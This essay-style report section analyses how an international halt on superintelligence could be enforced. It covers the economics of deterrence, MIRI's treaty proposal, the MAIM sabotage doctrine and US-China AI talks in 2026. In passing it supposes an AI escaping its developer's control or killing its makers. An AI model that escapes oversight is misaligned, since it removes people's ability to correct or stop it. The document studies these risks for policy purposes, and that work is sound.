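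That reply is persuasive for a project that needs to expand before it becomes dangerous. It is much weaker for an AI that could do great harm with the hardware it already has, for example by helping to design a biological weapon. Share of compute is therefore a good way to compare large projects in a race, but negotiators also have to consider what the hidden chips could do on their own. Alexander accepts a version of this point, writing that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible. He wants the world to have solved the main safety problems before then.

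### Should the authorities run a shadow project?

During a long halt, nobody would know what a covert project could achieve. If its methods improved by 1.5x a year, each hidden chip could do as much after ten years as about 58 chips can today. At 3x a year, it could do as much as about 59,000. Even if inspectors knew how many chips were missing, they could not tell whether they had weeks or decades to stop the project.

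Some people have suggested to MIRI that the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project. Its researchers would try to match the progress a cheater could make, using only as many chips as a cheater might have. If they advanced faster than expected, governments could tighten the limits or search harder for hidden projects.

The MIRI author has mixed feelings about the idea. Sometimes it seems like good security practice, similar to companies hiring people to attack their own computer systems. At other times it seems like asking "the good guys" to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the authorities might respond to a rival that doesn't exist by building the system they want to prevent. The author also argues that a halt would be unnecessary if international supervision could make developing superintelligence safe.

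A more limited shadow project would avoid some of this danger. Researchers could measure how much compute they need to match an existing model, and stop there. That would track improvements in efficiency without creating new abilities, though it could miss a method that works only at larger scale. The results would also help any real covert project, so the authorities would have to guard them as carefully as model weights. Any forecast of a covert project's progress would also be limited by uncertainty about the number of hidden chips. The upper end of MIRI's estimate is 50 times the lower end.

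## What would make states and companies outside the track hold back?

Governments may never learn how many chips a rival has hidden, but this matters less if the rival expects to lose by using them. Anyone deciding whether to build a forbidden system can weigh what they would gain by finishing it against what they would lose if caught. Enforcement makes building it less attractive, both to members of an agreement who are tempted to cheat and to states that never joined.

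### When does cheating stop paying?

Suppose a violator gains G if it completes the project and pays a penalty P if others discover and stop it first. If the chance of discovery is p, the violator can expect

(1 − p) × G − p × P

Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which means

p > G / (G + P)

If the gain equals the penalty, the chance of discovery has to exceed 50%. If the gain is nine times the penalty, that chance has to exceed 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

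The formula holds only if discovery ends the project. If a violator can continue openly after discovery and keep the gain, the condition becomes p > G / P, which no chance of discovery can satisfy unless the penalty is larger than the gain.

Experts disagree about how much a state would gain by winning an AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI might locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the rival's missiles, so that the state with the AI no longer feared retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, that human-level AI will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. If he is right, the winner of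 a race could not safely dictate to a nuclear-armed rival, so a smaller penalty would deter states from racing.

A government might also believe that a superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. If it counts success as a gain of G and disaster as a loss of L, and thinks the chance of disaster is q, its expected gain from finishing is only (1 − q) × G − q × L. The table uses G = 9, L = 36 and a penalty of 1.

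| Believed chance of disaster | Expected gain from finishing | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 15% | 2.25 | 69% |
| 20% or more | Zero or negative | None |

In this example, a moderate fear of extinction barely reduces the need for enforcement, but a slightly stronger fear removes it. If a government regarded extinction as hundreds of times worse than success is good, the probability of extinction at which it would hold back without enforcement would be below 1%.

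Fear of a disaster deters a government only if it believes that holding back would prevent the disaster. If it expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway, it may prefer to be in charge when that happens. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believes superintelligence would be built without him. Evidence that others have stopped may therefore matter as much as evidence of danger.

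### Tools from rewards to force

The mildest way to discourage cheating is to make membership valuable. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would offer more. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that other countries would get data centers on their territory, access to the resulting AI models and a share of the wealth. In return, they would follow rules on which they had little real vote.

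A member that would lose these benefits by cheating faces a larger penalty. In the earlier example, benefits worth 8 would raise the penalty from 1 to 9 and lower the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating from 90% to 50%. But the coalition has to be able to withdraw the benefits. It can cut off access to a model that runs in another country, but chips already inside the violator's borders would stay there and help the forbidden project.

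Trade limits put pressure on countries that stay out. Without foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, a non-member needs more time and money to catch up. This pressure is weaker on a state that already wants to stop relying on foreign chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, trade limits would still slow it down.

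Governments can use liability and criminal law against companies and individuals within their reach. Ordinary liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, is a poor deterrent to catastrophe because no company can pay more than it owns, and the courts might not survive. Penalties should therefore apply to the forbidden work itself, before anyone is harmed. Even then, a company that expects to gain $9 billion if it isn't caught and pay a $1 billion fine if it is will be deterred only if the chance of discovery is at least 90%.

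Personal penalties can deter people even when the chance of discovery is much lower. Suppose an engineer would earn a $1 million bonus from the same project and would give up $9 million to avoid prison. A 10% chance of discovery is enough to deter that engineer, and a company can't do the work if its engineers refuse. This reasoning does not apply to staff whose government has ordered the project and protects them from prosecution.

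Rewards for whistleblowers increase the chance of discovery. If the authorities paid informants 10–30% of the fine, as American financial regulators do, the person who reported the company would receive $100–300 million of the $1 billion fine. A larger fine would then deter violators both by costing more and by giving insiders a stronger reason to report them.

Economic sanctions punish a whole country, but they also harm the countries that impose them, and they do not stop the sanctioned country from using the chips it already has. North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons through two decades of United Nations sanctions. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage within a few years might accept sanctions until then.

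Sabotage and military force are the only tools on this list that could directly stop a determined state, because they can destroy the equipment a project needs. But they could also start a war, and they might not end the project, since the violator may have copies of its model and spare chips elsewhere.

### Enforcement in MIRI's agreement

Scher and colleagues designed their chip tracking and inspections to expose secret violations. Those measures would do nothing about a government that openly broke the rules or never accepted them. Their proposed agreement would deny such governments the means to build superintelligence and, if that failed, put them under increasingly severe pressure.

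Most of the denial measures apply to non-members. The coalition would ban exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to them and work to stop smuggling. If it found anyone working toward superintelligence, it would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. Members could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording broad enough to include cyberattacks and military strikes. Scher and colleagues compare these steps to past interventions against countries that violated arms control agreements.

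A country therefore could not escape the ban by refusing to join. The MIRI team argues that this is justified because anyone who builds superintelligence, anywhere, threatens everyone. However, a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, so a coalition that attacked a non-member's data center would need another legal basis. The United Nations Security Council could provide one, but even if the United States and China agreed not to use their vetoes, Russia, Britain or France could still block it.

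The MIRI team expects such confrontations to be rare because it thinks the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other country to join. This is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips and have no nuclear weapons, but less certain for Russia or India, which a coalition could not attack without risking nuclear retaliation.

The agreement would be hardest to enforce against the countries leading it. The United States and China would be the initial members of the Executive Council that governs it, and no third party could force either of them to comply. If one caught the other cheating, it would have to rely on its own means of stopping the project. The MIRI team acknowledges that leaders might then consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

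### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They published it in March 2025. Their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), needs no treaty. Its reasoning is as follows:

1. A state makes a bid for AI dominance.
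2. If it loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals may be at its mercy.
3. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case.
4. Sabotage is fairly easy, because data centers are vulnerable to hacking, to covert operations that spoil a training run, and to physical attack.
5. Since each state knows this, none dares to make the bid.

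Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they acknowledge it. They model the idea on mutual assured destruction, the principle that a nuclear power does not attack another because the victim would strike back. Unlike a nuclear power, which can retaliate after an attack, a state facing a rival's superintelligence project has to act before the project succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is.

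MAIM would deter only attempts at dominance, leaving each state free to advance its AI as far as its rivals would tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to keep strengthening their economies and armed forces with AI, and think voluntary pauses by industry cannot stop the race. MAIM could complement a restricted track by giving states a threat to use against those that refuse to join.

Critics of MAIM from the research institutes MIRI, RAND and IAPS have objected that its red lines are unclear, that governments cannot see enough of each other's projects, and that sabotage could escalate, according to Longterm Wiki. Supporters reply that MAIM describes the world as it is and could provide a basis for cooperation and verification.

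The red lines are unclear because AI improves by degrees. A missile launch is a distinct event, but no single training run obviously marks the change from building a useful research assistant to bidding for dominance. If a government doesn't know which step would provoke an attack, the threat of one cannot deter it from taking that step. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate. Their paper also lists defining red lines and surveilling rival projects among the "wicked" problems with no clear solution. They consider preparing cyberattacks on data centers a well-defined technical task by comparison.

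Even if the red lines are clear, states may struggle to tell whether a rival has crossed them. Satellites can show a large data center under construction, but not that researchers inside have found a much better training method. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their data centers more transparent. This would help with large, declared sites but much less with hidden ones, and it would require some of the same inspections as a treaty.

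In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI, when governments could misjudge each other. She suggests that faster development could make the world more stable. By this reasoning, a slowdown would prolong the most dangerous phase. But governments could also reduce the ambiguity through inspections, without hurrying toward a technology they might not be able to control.

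Escalation is the most serious objection, because a strike on a data center is an attack on another country's territory. The victim might retaliate against the attacker's data centers or other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues propose starting with covert operations and building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions reduce the harm from a strike, but neither government would know how far the other would escalate.

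The claim that MAIM already exists is only partly convincing. Major powers can attack data centers, and fear of such attacks may already make them more cautious. But the companies building the most capable AI have kept advancing with their governments' encouragement, and no rival state has publicly said what would make it strike.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

As of late 2026, the United States and China are discussing AI risks but have not agreed to limit development. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so American statements that use the term may not refer to systems smarter than humans.

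During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and China set up talks on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese version of the agreement calls them the AI Dialogue. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

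On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. The plan included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

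Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xi called for more coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But a ban would need a specific definition of superintelligence, which Trump said they had not discussed.

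On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed and would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. He also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi promoted wider adoption of AI in his own speech. Earlier that week, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that China rents abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

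The incident channel could help if a model escaped its developer's control or was used to attack a power grid. But neither government has promised to report its own training runs or let the other inspect them, so the agreements do not yet address secret projects. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Could enforcement create a dangerous power?

An authority able to track chips, monitor researchers and attack data centers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their plan. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company may build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might then control it. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts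 some nuclear research.

This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the new surveillance long before they faced the threat that justifies it. If nobody can control superintelligence, concentrated human power is not the main danger, and the case for enforcement rests on preventing extinction.

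The MIRI team suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Shared control conflicts with the plan's aim of requiring only a few parties to change the agreement, so that they can respond quickly. A council of two could act fast, but most of the world would live under rules that only the United States and China could change. A wider council could reserve quick decisions for emergencies and require broad approval for any new power.

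### What if the agreement collapses?

Arms control agreements often end while the danger they address remains. Alexander cites the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades. Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. By his account, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He thinks the biggest risk of moving too slowly is that an AI agreement will collapse, and that the parties should achieve what they want from it within a decade or two.

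Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI Futures Project estimated a roughly 48% chance that its proposed agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the cumulative risk would be 73% over 20 years and 86% over 30. A halt lasting several decades, like MIRI's, would need a much more durable agreement.

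A collapse would be more dangerous if members had continued to build chips for permitted uses. Suppose the number of chips doubled every two years and training methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year. After ten years, there would be 32 times as many chips, and each could do as much as 58 chips could at the start. If the agreement then ended, developers could suddenly use about 1,850 times as much effective computing power for training as when the agreement began. If the number of chips had stayed constant, the increase would be 58-fold.

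Limiting chip production is the simplest way to reduce this overhang, although it would also reduce the benefits that give countries a reason to join. The MIRI team considered a stricter version of its plan that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The team rejected this version to keep current AI applications available.

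Plan A would allow chip production to continue but make the chips easy to destroy. China would put data centers in Canada and the United States would put them in Mongolia, so that each could disable the other's data centers without attacking its homeland. Friedman objects that this would leave each government's valuable data centers within the other's reach. In a crisis, each would be tempted to seize or destroy the other's before losing its own, and a false alarm could set off the destruction. He also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree to host the data centers.

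### Why would governments agree at all?

Friedman's main criticism of Plan A is that it assumes the political change it needs. Plan A gives itself only a 3–15% chance of happening, he reports, and is presented as a recommendation. Alexander similarly says that the scenario assumes the United States will act wisely, while other countries act in their own interests. According to Plan A, China would plausibly agree, partly because it is behind in the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

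Friedman sees that benefit as the obstacle, because Plan A would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to inspections that expose military work. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which control parts of the chip supply, would also demand something in return.

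Fear of the race could overcome this disagreement if both countries shared enough of it. Suppose each values winning at 100. The United States thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and China thinks it has a 40% chance, so at least one of them is too optimistic. The United States would want at least 70 from a deal and China at least 40, but there is only 100 to divide. If both also believed that the race had a 10% chance of killing everyone, they would settle for 63 and 36, and a deal would become possible. If they feared the race less or were more optimistic about winning, their demands could again add up to more than 100.

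Even then, each government would have to trust that its share would last. Inspections can show whether a rival is keeping the rules, but they can't guarantee that a later president or party leader will still find the bargain worthwhile. Friedman would therefore start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. His examples include crisis hotlines, joint tests for specific dangerous abilities and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have begun talks on similar subjects.

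Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They believe leaders would be willing to make a full agreement if they understood the risk, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. But they warn that delay lets AI chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. A gradual approach may be the only one governments would accept today, though each year it takes would leave inspectors with more hardware to find.
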